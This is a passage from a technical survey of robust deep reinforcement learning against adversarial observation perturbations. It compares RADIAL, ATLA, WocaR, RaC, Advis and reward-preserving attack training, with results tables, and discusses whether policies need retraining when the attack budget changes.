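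### RADIAL: weighing mistakes by their cost

The SA-DQN penalty treats a switch between two nearly equal actions as seriously as a switch to a terrible one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which takes the cost of the mistake into account. It trains on

L = κ · L_nominal + (1 − κ) · L_adv

Here κ weights the ordinary loss, so a smaller κ means more emphasis on robustness, the reverse of its role in the SA methods. For DQN, the adversarial loss for a state s in which the agent took action a is

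L_adv = Σ_y D(y) · max(0, Q_high(s, y, ε) − Q_low(s, a, ε) + D(y)/2)

where D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) is the cost of taking y instead of a. Q_high and Q_low are upper and lower bounds on the Q-values over the ε-ball, and they are the only place where the budget appears. RADIAL computes them with interval bound propagation, which is cheaper and looser than the method behind SA-DQN. The D(y)/2 term adds a safety margin, so the loss reaches zero only when the two ranges are some distance apart.

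Suppose the Q-values are 5.0 for left, 4.9 for staying put and 1.0 for right, and the bounds allow each to move by 1.5 in either direction. The agent goes left. The SA-DQN penalty is 2.9 and comes entirely from staying put, which is only 0.1 worse than going left. In RADIAL, staying put contributes 0.1 × 2.95, or about 0.3. Most of the loss comes from going right, the worse mistake, which contributes 4 × 1 = 4 because its range lies only 1 below the range for left and the loss requires a gap of 2.

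The PPO version of RADIAL also uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which compares an action's probability before and after an update. PPO minimises the average of −min(ρA, clip(ρ)A), where clipping keeps ρ close to 1. RADIAL replaces π(a|s) in this formula with its worst value over the ε-ball, which is the lowest possible probability if the advantage is positive and the highest if it is negative. For example, suppose an action had a probability of 0.20 before the update, now has 0.22, and could have anything from 0.15 to 0.30 under attack. RADIAL then replaces the ratio of 1.1 with 0.75 if the advantage is positive, or with 1.5 if it is negative.

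At ε = 1/255, RADIAL-DQN matched or beat SA-DQN under PGD in all four Atari games that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, but the RoadRunner scores were almost equal, at 44,445 and 44,300. They differed far more in a second test, which used bound propagation at every step to list the actions an attacker might be able to trigger, and had the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770 and SA-DQN scored 0. The bounds can include actions that no real perturbation would trigger, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that an attack that destructive exists.

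The robot tests used only the MAD attack. On Walker2d at ε = 0.075, RADIAL-PPO scored 4,475, compared with 3,264 for SA-PPO and 1,283 for PPO. On Hopper at the same budget, the two robust methods scored about the same (3,252 and 3,165). On HalfCheetah, at the training budget of 0.15, SA-PPO scored slightly higher than RADIAL-PPO (4,173 compared with 4,009). MAD misses many weaknesses that learned attackers find, so these scores probably overstate the robustness of both methods.

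Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, robust training lowered the unattacked score from 8.31 to 7.12 on the training levels. This drop disappeared on unseen levels, where PPO scored 6.65 and RADIAL scored 6.66. In Jumper, a smaller drop remained on unseen levels, from 4.22 with PPO to 3.85 with RADIAL.

### ATLA: training against an attacker that learns

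SA and RADIAL both make the network less sensitive to its input. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues argued that this leaves a second weakness in the policy itself. They showed this in a small grid with a goal and some traps, where the agent stored its policy in a table, so there was no neural network to attack. The agent easily reached the goal on its own, but an attacker who could shift its observed position by one cell repeatedly made it walk into a trap. A policy with memory, computed by a planning program for that particular attacker, avoided almost all of the damage.

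Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains the agent against the SA-RL attacker. Each round has two stages. First, the attacker's weights stay fixed while the agent plays under attack and PPO improves its policy. Then the agent's weights stay fixed while the attacker improves in turn. In both stages, the attacker proposes a change Δ and the agent sees

ŝ = clip(s + Δ, s − ε, s + ε)

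The budget enters at this clipping step. The loss function contains no ε, so the budget affects the agent only through the observations it learns from. The agent must also train on the false observations. Training it on the true states gave worse results, even though they are more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA with an ordinary network and with an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps. They trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell again gives the unattacked return and the lowest return under attack, now across six attack types, including SA-RL. The budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.

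| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA, LSTM and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

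According to the paper's text, ATLA with an ordinary network outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the published scores it did worse on both. ATLA outscored SA-PPO on those two tasks only with an LSTM, and even then it scored far lower on Ant. An LSTM without robust training was not enough either, with a lowest return of −886 on HalfCheetah.

The combination of ATLA, an LSTM and the SA penalty had the best worst-case result on all four robots, which supports the idea that there are two weaknesses to repair. Increasing the SA penalty alone did not have the same effect. On Hopper, no value of κ brought SA-PPO up to the level of the ATLA agents, and at κ = 1 its return without an attack fell to 1,436.

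### WocaR: estimating the damage without an attacker

ATLA has to collect extra experience to train its attacker. WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by learning to estimate the harm an attacker could do. It also responds to the objection that the SA penalty keeps an agent's actions stable without ensuring that they lead to good outcomes.

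Suppose a robot can cross a canyon on a narrow bridge, for a return of 10, or take a detour, for a return of 8. On the bridge, some false observation within the budget would make it step off, for a return of −100. On the detour, no false observation affects the return. The SA penalty can make the robot's actions on the bridge less sensitive to false observations, but it doesn't favor the detour because it doesn't depend on reward.

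WocaR trains a second Q-function for the worst case. Andam and colleagues give its equation as

Q_wc(s, a) = average of [r + γ · min over a′ in A_ε(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′)]

Here A_ε(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker with budget ε could make the agent take in the next state s′. The budget enters through this set, and bound propagation can give an outer bound on it. The rewards and next states come from ordinary experience, so training doesn't require running an attacker. In the example, Q_wc is −100 for the bridge and 8 for the detour. The PPO version replaces the advantage in the clipped loss with Q_wc, which makes actions with a good worst case more likely.

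The WocaR loss did poorly when Andam and colleagues tested it on its own. Their HalfCheetah agent scored 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the strongest one. After they added the SA penalty, the lowest score was 4,397. This is plausibly because nothing in the WocaR loss makes the network less sensitive. If an attacker can trigger almost any action in almost any state, Q_wc is low everywhere and gives the agent little guidance.

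### One penalty in three bounds

Researchers had noticed for some time that adding the SA penalty to other methods makes them more robust. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation. They write J for the policy's expected discounted return without an attack and J_wc for its return under the worst attacker, and derive three upper limits on the loss:

- SA: J − J_wc ≤ α · E[D]
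- RADIAL: J − J_wc ≤ −E[A(s, a_wc)]/(1 − γ) + α_A · E[D]
- WocaR: J − J_wc ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + 2α · E[D]

E is the average over states the unattacked policy visits, and D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. The constant α is the corrected 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)², and α_A is 2γ max|A|/(1 − γ)². In the second line, a_wc is an action the agent takes under attack. In the third, a is an action it takes without an attack, and A_wc is the advantage calculated from worst-case values. Apart from PPO's clipping, the first terms of the last two bounds are the RADIAL and WocaR losses. D, which the SA penalty reduces, appears in all three bounds.

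The first term of the RADIAL bound estimates the damage from bad actions in the states the agent normally visits. The second accounts for an attacked agent ending up in different states, where the damage could be greater. Reducing only the first term does not control this second risk.

The WocaR bound in the third line is only a rearrangement of the first line. By a standard identity, which the paper also uses, E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1 − γ) equals J − J_wc, the loss from attack. The third line therefore bounds this loss by minus itself plus 2α · E[D]. The bound cannot explain why the WocaR training loss helps, because its first term goes down when the loss from attack goes up.

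Another result in the paper explains this better by comparing a new policy with the previous one, using the previous policy's A_wc. If the new policy prefers actions with a higher A_wc, and neither the attack nor the update changes its action probabilities much, its worst-case return cannot fall by much and in some cases must rise. This supports combining the WocaR loss with the SA penalty.

### Robustness as a constraint

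The SA, RADIAL and WocaR methods all add a robustness term with a fixed weight, which designers choose by trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead set a target for robustness and let the weight adjust during training. The agent maximises J subject to a limit on J − J_wc, for example 20% of the current return. Since nobody can measure J_wc during training, one of the upper bounds, written C, stands in for the loss. After each batch, the weight λ changes by

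λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (C − allowed loss))

so it rises while the constraint is violated and falls once the policy satisfies it. Using the SA bound gives RaC-SA (RaC stands for "robustness as a constraint"), and using the RADIAL bound gives RaC-Radial. A third method, RaC-Mono, requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next. In all three, ε enters through the calculation of D, as in the SA penalty. They use the full training budget from the first step, without a schedule.

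The implementation departs from the theory in three ways. It drops the terms for the change between successive policies and relies on PPO's clipping to keep that change small. It estimates the largest reward or advantage from the latest batch, and it rescales the gradient of C to the same size as the gradient of J. Because the implementation drops the policy-change terms, the worst-case guarantee can fail by an amount that depends on how far the policy moves in each update.

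The constants may also be too large for λ to work as intended. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every reward equals the largest one, R. The return is then 100R, and a 20% tolerance allows a loss of 20R. Since α is 20,000R, RaC-SA meets its constraint only if the average distance is below 0.001. For a Gaussian policy, this means that an attack shifts the mean by less than 0.25% of a standard deviation, and few policies are likely to be so insensitive. If a policy were more sensitive, λ would rise to the maximum the designer set (between 0.05 and 1 in the experiments), and the method would then have a fixed weight again.

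If that happened, the tolerance should make little difference, but in the tests it changed scores a lot, with no consistent pattern. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah scored 888 at a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 at 20% and 3,769 at 50%. RaC-SA on Walker2d scored 4,858, 4,564 and 1,679 at the same tolerances. Each setting had only three training seeds, so luck may account for some of the variation. The method also replaces one hand-tuned number with three: the tolerance, the step size for λ and the maximum λ.

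### The 2026 comparison

Andam and colleagues trained eight methods on three robots for 2 million steps each and tested them against the 2,328 trained attackers described earlier, with 1,000 episodes per attack. Each cell gives the unattacked return and the lowest return across the three attack families.

| Training | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
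| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| RADIAL and SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR and SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
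| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

The clearest result is that combining methods helps. Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR raised the lowest return on every robot, and on Walker2d the increase was from a few hundred to around 4,000. A RaC method had the highest lowest return in each column, but not always the same method. RaC-Radial led on Hopper and Walker2d but did worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, it led WocaR with SA by only 200 points, while its returns under attack had standard deviations of more than 1,300.

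The selection procedure makes small differences even harder to interpret. Andam and colleagues chose agents with good unattacked returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, and reported the best remaining agent after the full evaluation. A method with more settings to try has more chances to produce an agent that scores well by chance, and the search for RaC-SA covered at least twice as many combinations as the search for SA. The 2021 ATLA study avoided this problem by reporting the median agent.

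Training runs of the same method can also produce very different agents. Under attack, the SA agent for Walker2d scored 401 in the 2026 study, while the median SA-PPO agent in the 2021 ATLA study scored 2,908 at the same budget. The 2026 attacks were more thorough, but the agents also differed without an attack, when the 2026 agent scored 6,129 and the 2021 agent scored 4,487.

The comparison covers only methods that add a term to the loss, so it leaves out ATLA. The ATLA agent with an LSTM and the SA penalty had a lowest return of 1,772 on Hopper, higher than that of any of the eight methods here, but it faced hundreds of attackers instead of thousands. These two papers therefore don't show which approach is stronger. In both papers, the attackers had exactly the budget the agents had trained for.

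## Must a policy be retrained when the budget changes?

The budget can change after training. A designer may learn that a sensor is easier to tamper with than expected, or may want to know how a saved policy would perform against a stronger attacker. The designer has five possible responses.

| Response | Where the new ε goes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test again | The attack | A new upper estimate of the same policy's worst-case return |
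| Recompute a certificate | Bound propagation or a similar calculation | A new proved limit for the same policy |
| Change a setting of the running agent | A defence that runs alongside the policy | Different behaviour from the same weights |
| Fine-tune | The training method, starting from a saved policy | New weights |
| Train from the start | The training method, starting from random weights | New weights |

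A claim that a method "adapts to any ε" could refer to any row of this table. Only fine-tuning and training from scratch count as retraining, because only they change the policy's weights. Changing a setting works only for agents that run a defence with its own ε. The policies that SA, RADIAL, WocaR and ATLA produce have no such setting.

For those methods, the algorithm is the same at every budget and ε is one of its training settings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) present a code library in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. Its settings file for the SA penalty stores the training budget as a single number, the final value of the ε schedule. Changing that number does not alter a saved policy, so a policy aimed at the new ε needs additional training steps.

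Published agents are also not always trained with the ε stated as their budget. Andam and colleagues found that the original WocaR code used a fixed perturbation of 0.01 in every environment, whatever the intended budget, to work out which actions an attacker could trigger.

A policy trained for one budget may still do well enough at another, and in one direction this is provable.

### Why a guarantee covers smaller budgets

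As the SA-MDP equation implies, the worst-case return of a fixed policy never rises as ε grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every perturbation available to a weaker one. This holds even if the agent or the attacker has memory, and also for undiscounted scores. It requires one perturbation set to contain the other, which must be checked when the norms differ. On Hopper, where observations have 11 coordinates, a guarantee at ε = 0.34 in ℓ2 covers an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1, but a guarantee at ε = 0.1 in ℓ2 does not.

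If a policy provably earns at least 3,000 against every attacker at ε = 0.1, it also earns at least 3,000 at ε = 0.05, but the guarantee does not extend to ε = 0.11. In the three-state example, the ordinary best policy has a value of 100 from every state until ε reaches 1, when its value from S1 drops to 0.

Attacks carry over in the opposite direction, from smaller budgets to larger ones. A perturbation within 0.05 is also within 0.075, so a score measured at the smaller budget is also an upper estimate of the worst-case return at the larger one. If a policy's measured score rises as ε grows, either the attack at the larger budget was too weak or the difference is noise.

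The proof does not show that a policy trained at a large ε is the best choice for a small ε. SA-DQN's four-point loss in Freeway, for example, occurs even without an attacker. A designer who expects a weaker attacker can safely keep the old policy, and would retrain only to recover some nominal return.

### What a fair test at several budgets involves

The tester has to optimise the attack again at each ε. Scaling a perturbation from 0.05 to 0.1 is not enough, because the network isn't linear and the most damaging direction may differ. SA-RL and PA-AD attackers need new training, since ε determines which observations they can show the agent and a stronger attacker also drives it into different states. With Robust Sarsa, the tester only has to repeat the search for the perturbed observation ŝ. The Q-function can be reused because it describes the frozen policy without an attack and so does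 not depend on ε.

The attackers' training settings also matter. Andam and colleagues trained six defended agents, ran the same 432 PA-AD configurations against each, and compared the strongest 5% of configurations for each agent. These overlapped very little, so settings that worked well against one agent often worked poorly against another. They did not repeat the comparison across budgets, but it would be risky to assume the best settings at one ε remain the best at the next.

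At each budget, an agent should be judged by its lowest score against any attacker. In one paper's comparison of five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers, both the mean and the median ranked an agent that some attackers defeated completely above one that no attacker defeated completely. Conditional value at risk, the average score against the worst few per cent of attackers, is a less severe alternative. The percentage chosen can change the ranking. On Walker2d, the paper's new method beat SA when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and lost when it covered more.

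Retesting a policy at a new budget takes far more steps than training it. The full test uses 1,896 SA-RL or PA-AD attackers, each trained for 2 million steps, as many as the agent itself, for a total of about 3.8 billion steps. The test takes roughly 1,382 processor hours per agent and budget, so testing one agent at five budgets would take about 6,900 hours. Sampling fewer attackers saves time but weakens the test. In trials with 7 to 56 randomly chosen Robust Sarsa configurations, none found a stronger attack than the full grid.

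### Fixed policies at other budgets

Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO and SA-PPO agents at several values of ε in an appendix to the 2020 paper, with five attacks and 50 episodes for each point. SA-PPO's lowest score was higher than PPO's at every ε they tried. This is encouraging, but the attacks did not include SA-RL or PA-AD, which came later. The comparison also doesn't show whether an SA-PPO agent trained for each new ε would have done better.

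There are more detailed figures for Advis (adversarial importance sampling), the method that Andam and colleagues introduced in September 2026. It builds on importance sampling, a way to estimate how one policy would perform from the experience of another. Each recorded run gets a weight that says how much more or less likely the other policy would have been to take the same actions. Advis uses this to estimate the return under attack from runs in which nobody attacked:

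1. The agent plays normally and records its runs.
2. Bound propagation gives the range of action probabilities that an attacker with budget ε could cause in each recorded state.
3. From this range, Advis picks a worst-case probability for each recorded action by the same rule as RADIAL.
4. Advis divides each of these worst-case probabilities by the probability under the policy that collected the data, and multiplies the ratios along the run:

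w = Π π_wc(aₖ|sₖ) / π_old(aₖ|sₖ)

5. The average of w times the return estimates the return under attack, and the training loss pushes this estimate up or penalises its distance from the normal return.

If the ratio is 0.75 on two consecutive steps, RADIAL treats the steps separately, but Advis multiplies the ratios to give the pair a weight of 0.56, because the attacker can interfere repeatedly. This multiplication is a problem in long runs, because if every ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003. Advis therefore uses short windows of each run and estimators that reduce variance but introduce some bias, and it raises ε gradually over the first 75% of training.

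The estimate is not a bound on the worst-case return, because Step 3 picks the worst case separately for each action, and there may be no single false observation that produces all of those probabilities at once.

At the usual budgets, Advis had the best worst-case score of six methods on all three robots: 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. Plain ATLA, without an LSTM or the SA penalty, scored 343, 869 and 222 against the same attackers. The best methods in the other 2026 comparison by Andam and colleagues scored higher than Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

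The next table shows results for different attack budgets, using only the Robust Sarsa attack. The scores at the usual budgets match the main results, so the saved agents appear to be the same throughout.

| Robot (training budget) | Attack budget | SA | RADIAL | Advis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | none | 4,903 | 4,054 | 4,781 |
| | 0.05 | 3,941 | 4,035 | 4,644 |
| | 0.075 | 3,909 | 4,036 | 4,575 |
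| | 0.15 | 3,796 | 4,028 | 4,119 |
| Hopper (0.075) | none | 3,555 | 3,487 | 2,600 |
| | 0.05 | 1,366 | 1,004 | 2,006 |
| | 0.075 | 1,363 | 859 | 1,613 |
| | 0.1 | 1,079 | 820 | 1,116 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | none | 6,129 | 3,114 | 4,627 |
| | 0.05 | 803 | 543 | 3,190 |
| | 0.075 | 410 | 542 | 1,936 |
| | 0.1 | 107 | 476 | 910 |

Advis scored highest at every attack budget above zero, but its lead shrank quickly beyond the training budget. When ε rose from 0.05 to 0.1 on Walker2d, Advis lost 71% of its score and SA lost 87%. RADIAL lost only 12%, but it started with a much lower score. On Hopper at ε = 0.1, Advis and SA differed by 37 points, with standard deviations above 500, so they were effectively tied.

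The HalfCheetah tests used only budgets up to the training budget, where the proof already shows that the worst-case score can't be lower than at the training budget itself. The agents differed in how much they gained from a weaker attack. Reducing the budget from 0.15 to 0.05 raised Advis's score by 526 points and RADIAL's by 7. On Hopper, the better agent depended on the attack. SA scored 955 points more than Advis with no attack, but 640 fewer at a budget of 0.05.

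These scores probably overstate the agents' robustness, because Robust Sarsa was not always the strongest attack. For example, it reduced the SA agent's score on Walker2d to 410 at ε = 0.075, but SA-RL reduced the same agent's score to 401 at ε = 0.05. Since every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.075, the better estimate for 0.075 is 401 or less.

None of this shows whether retraining would have helped. To find out, someone has to train policies at several budgets and test each one at several budgets.

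### Crossing training strength with test strength

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment of this kind, although its main test concerns changes to the world rather than false observations. An agent treats simulated patients with advanced prostate cancer. Each month it decides whether to give or pause a drug, based on the history of a blood marker called PSA. The goal is to delay when the tumour grows 20% beyond its original size. The simulation stops after 65 months.

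The robustness setting is a radius ρ between 0 and 1. In a fraction ρ of the months, an adversary chooses the disease's behaviour from 32 variants of tumour growth and competition between cells. In the other months, the variant is random. Because ρ describes patient dynamics, its values do not correspond to values of ε. The proof above still applies, since an adversary with a larger ρ still has every option it had before.

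Xie and colleagues trained policies at three radii and tested them at five, training a new adversary against each policy. The table gives the average number of months before progression for 1,000 simulated patients.

| Test condition | No robust training | Trained at ρ = 0.1 | Trained at ρ = 0.25 | Trained at ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 50.35 | 48.13 | 48.77 | 48.45 |
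| ρ = 0 | 45.74 | 53.45 | 53.31 | 53.07 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 44.20 | 51.20 | 51.06 | 50.88 |
| ρ = 0.25 | 39.12 | 46.49 | 46.57 | 46.50 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 30.98 | 37.88 | 38.44 | 39.72 |
| ρ = 1 | 17.46 | 23.38 | 23.26 | 25.08 |

Retraining for a stronger adversary helped, since the best training radius grew with the test radius, but it helped much less than having some robust training. The three robust policies were always within 1.84 months of each other, and within 0.4 months up to ρ = 0.25. Whenever the disease could vary, all three beat the policy without robust training by at least 5.8 months.

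Robust training lowered performance in the original model by 1.58 to 2.22 months, or 3% to 4%. The policy trained at the smallest radius lost the most, so the loss did not rise steadily with the radius. With only three training seeds per policy, differences this small may be due to chance.

In one row of the full results, the score rises when the budget increases from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.1. An existing clinical rule, which pauses the drug when PSA has halved and resumes it when PSA returns to its starting level, averaged 19.04 months at ρ = 0 and 19.13 at ρ = 0.1. A larger budget cannot improve the true worst case, so either the adversary at ρ = 0.1 was slightly too weak or the difference is noise.

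A separate test added random, non-adversarial errors to the PSA readings, with ε = 0.2 on a logarithmic scale (about 20%). The policy trained on exact readings fell from 50.35 months to 32.96. A policy trained with the errors reached 44.49, and the one trained at ρ = 0.25 without reading errors reached 38.65. The size of the error matters because a safety rule restarts the drug when measured PSA returns to its starting level, and an error larger than log 1.2 (about 0.18) can hide the tumour's regrowth until after progression. Xie and colleagues tested only one value of ε, so their results don't show how sharply performance changes around that threshold.

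It is uncertain how far these findings apply to observation attacks, but *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that adapting the attack strength during training gives more robustness across a range of strengths than training at a single strength.

### The price of a new run

On Atari, Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours to train a plain DQN agent on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. SA-DQN took about 40 hours with a gradient search for the worst observation and about 50 with bound propagation. The card dates from 2017, so the same runs would be faster today, but they lasted only 6 million frames, compared with the 20 million that the paper describes as usual for DQN. Zhang and colleagues also tried three penalty weights, so repeating their search for a new ε would take 120 to 150 hours per game on the same card.

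The robot policies are small networks, and robust training adds less training time. In Andam and colleagues' HalfCheetah timings, SA took 1.9 times as long as plain PPO, RADIAL took 2.0 times as long, and ATLA took 2.1 to 3.9 times as long, depending on the attacker. Advis took 1.4 times as long with similar batch sizes. For these robots, most of the effort of retraining goes into testing the new policy afterwards.

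Judging from the ε schedules, some training could be reused when the budget changes, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The opening steps of SA-DQN and SA-DDPG, before the penalty starts, are the same for every target budget, so a designer could save the complete training state at that point and start every later run from it. Each later run would then skip half the steps of SA-DDPG or a quarter of those of SA-DQN. The skipped SA-DQN steps are the fast ones, however, and at plain DQN speed they would take less than 4 of the 40 to 50 hours.

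SA-PPO might save more training. On Hopper, it gradually raises ε to 0.075, passing 0.05 after 1 million steps. For a new budget of 0.05, a designer could resume from a policy saved at that point and train it for another 0.5 million steps with ε held at 0.05, instead of repeating all 2 million steps. For a budget of 0.1, the designer could continue from the final policy, raising ε at the same rate for 0.5 million steps and then holding it at 0.1 for another 0.5 million.

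Policies saved early in an ε schedule may be less robust than their ε implies. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA code, which several later projects reused, added far too little noise to its Langevin search when ε was small. Without enough noise, the search can stay near the true state, so the penalty early in training may have been close to zero.

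## Can one training run prepare a policy for many budgets?

Training a new policy for every budget takes time, and a designer may not know the attack budget in advance. The designer can instead vary ε during training so that one policy learns to cope with a range of attacks. The training algorithm can draw ε at random, raise it in steps, or adapt it to the agent's current state. A designer can also train several policies and let the agent choose among them while it runs. The ordinary ε schedules in SA-PPO and SA-DQN also pass through many budgets, but they are meant to prepare the policy for a single target budget.

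### Fixed and random strengths

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott and colleagues tested whether random values of ε work better than a fixed one. They took a SAC agent that had already trained on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps and trained copies of it under attack for another 30 million. Some copies faced the same ε throughout, while others faced values drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum.

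The main attack takes one gradient step. It keeps the critic's input at the true state s and calculates how the critic's value changes as the agent's observation changes. If g is that gradient, the agent sees

ŝ = s − ε · g/‖g‖₂

This moves the observation by a distance of exactly ε in ℓ2, in the direction that lowers the value of the agent's action fastest.

Each agent trained at a fixed attack strength ε performed well against attacks of that strength, but much less well against considerably weaker or stronger ones. The agents trained on random strengths performed well against a wider range.

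Training at a large ε didn't prepare an agent for a small one, probably because every perturbation had a length of exactly ε, so the agent never practised on smaller errors. It could have learned to correct for an error of one particular size, and that correction would itself be a mistake when the error was smaller. A real attacker with the same budget could exploit this by making a smaller change, which is why a guarantee at a large budget has to cover every smaller budget too. If an agent's score falls at a smaller ε, its score at the training budget overstates its worst-case return at that budget.

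### Attacks that leave something to learn from

Uniform sampling sets the attack strength without regard to the agent's situation. A strong attack can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross, leaving the agent with no useful feedback, while the same attack might do little harm in an open field. Some earlier methods adjust the attack to the agent's overall progress. Schott and colleagues describe one, A2P-SAC, which strengthens its attacks when the agent performs well and weakens them when training becomes unstable. Their own method instead sets the strength separately in each state.

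The method limits the damage an attack can do. For a state s and action a, let Q_max be the best possible return without an attack, and let Q_min be the best possible return against the strongest attacker with the full budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving if some policy adapted to it can still earn at least

Q_min + α(Q_max − Q_min)

If Q_max is 100, Q_min is 20 and α is 0.6, a well-adapted agent must still be able to earn a return of at least 68 under the attack. Every attack within the budget qualifies at α = 0, while only those that such an agent could fully overcome qualify at α = 1.

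α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. In the earlier canyon example, the bridge was worth 10 without an attack and −100 with one, while the detour was worth 8 either way. If the attacker always pushes the return down to the permitted minimum, then at α = 0.6 the bridge is worth 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34, and the agent learns to take the detour. The bridge is better only when α is above about 0.98. In general, the agent gives up the option that is better without an attack when doing so improves the worst-case return by more than α/(1 − α) times the return it loses without an attack, a factor of 1.5 at α = 0.6.

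The maximum budget also matters. If it is large enough for an attacker to reduce every option to the same minimum return, the lowest returns the attacker is permitted to cause rank the options in the same order as their unattacked returns. The agent may then learn to recover from false observations, but it has no reason to prefer safer routes.

To put this into practice, the method splits a perturbation into a direction A of length 1 and a magnitude ε, so that ŝ = s + εA. An existing attack supplies the direction. The method chooses the magnitude at each step as follows:

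1. One critic network estimates the agent's return without an attack and under a constant attack at the maximum budget, which is 0.3 in the main experiment. These two estimates and α give the minimum return to preserve.
2. A second critic takes the state and a possible ε as inputs. It estimates the return if the next perturbation has that magnitude and later ones follow the reward-preserving rule.
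3. The algorithm tries 40 magnitudes, starting at 0.3 and multiplying by 0.75 each time. It keeps the largest one that preserves enough return, ε*.
4. It draws the actual ε from an exponential distribution that puts 99% of its probability below ε*, and cuts off any value above 0.5.

For example, suppose the minimum is 68 and the second critic estimates a return of 60 at ε = 0.3, 66 at 0.225 and 71 at 0.169. The algorithm then sets ε* to 0.169. Because of the random draw in the last step, the critics train on many magnitudes, including a few that are too strong.

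The definition refers to the best policy adapted to each attack, which is unknown during training. The critics instead estimate returns for a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it, so the method doesn't guarantee that the attack preserves a fraction α of the possible return. The critics also have to keep learning as the agent changes, because if their estimates become outdated, the chosen magnitude can drop to zero or stay at the maximum.

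### How far the HalfCheetah result reaches

Schott and colleagues trained three seeds per setting and ran 20 evaluation episodes at each checkpoint. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over the whole range of attack strengths, and α = 0.6 worked best. The α = 0.6 agent earned more reward than the fixed-strength and uniform agents, both without an attack and at every ε tested under the main attack.

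They found a similar pattern with random noise and with a second gradient attack. At a few strengths, agents tuned to those conditions did slightly better than the α = 0.6 agent, but they did worse when there was no attack or a stronger one.

This is good evidence that training at one strength can be a poor choice, but much weaker evidence that α = 0.6 is a good setting elsewhere. The experiment covers one robot and one learning algorithm, and the tests used only random noise and single-step gradient attacks, not SA-RL or PA-AD. The strongest attack in the appendix tests, 0.2 in ℓ2, was also small. The usual HalfCheetah budget of 0.15 in ℓ∞ allows changes of up to 0.62 in ℓ2 across the robot's 17 coordinates, assuming both budgets apply to observations on the same scale.

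The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the state. The exponential draw averages only about 22% of ε*. Even where ε* is 0.3, the average perturbation is about 0.065, compared with 0.15 for a uniform draw from 0 to 0.3. The reward-preserving agent therefore saw many weak attacks and a few strong ones. That mixture might be good even if it were the same in every state. The experiment did not include an agent trained on exponential draws with a constant ε*, which would have separated the two explanations.

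### Raising the budget in steps

A curriculum starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) used one to train Atari agents at much larger budgets than the usual 1/255. Its method, BCL, starts from a RADIAL-DQN agent that can already cope with ε = 3/255 and raises the budget by 1/255 at a time.

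At each budget, BCL can train several agents from the best one so far. It keeps the agent with the highest combined score, which is its unattacked score plus the average of its scores under attack at the current and previous budgets. The unattacked score matters because agents that do well without an attack tend to stay more stable in later training. A faster version tests the saved agent at higher budgets and skips the budgets that the agent can already withstand.

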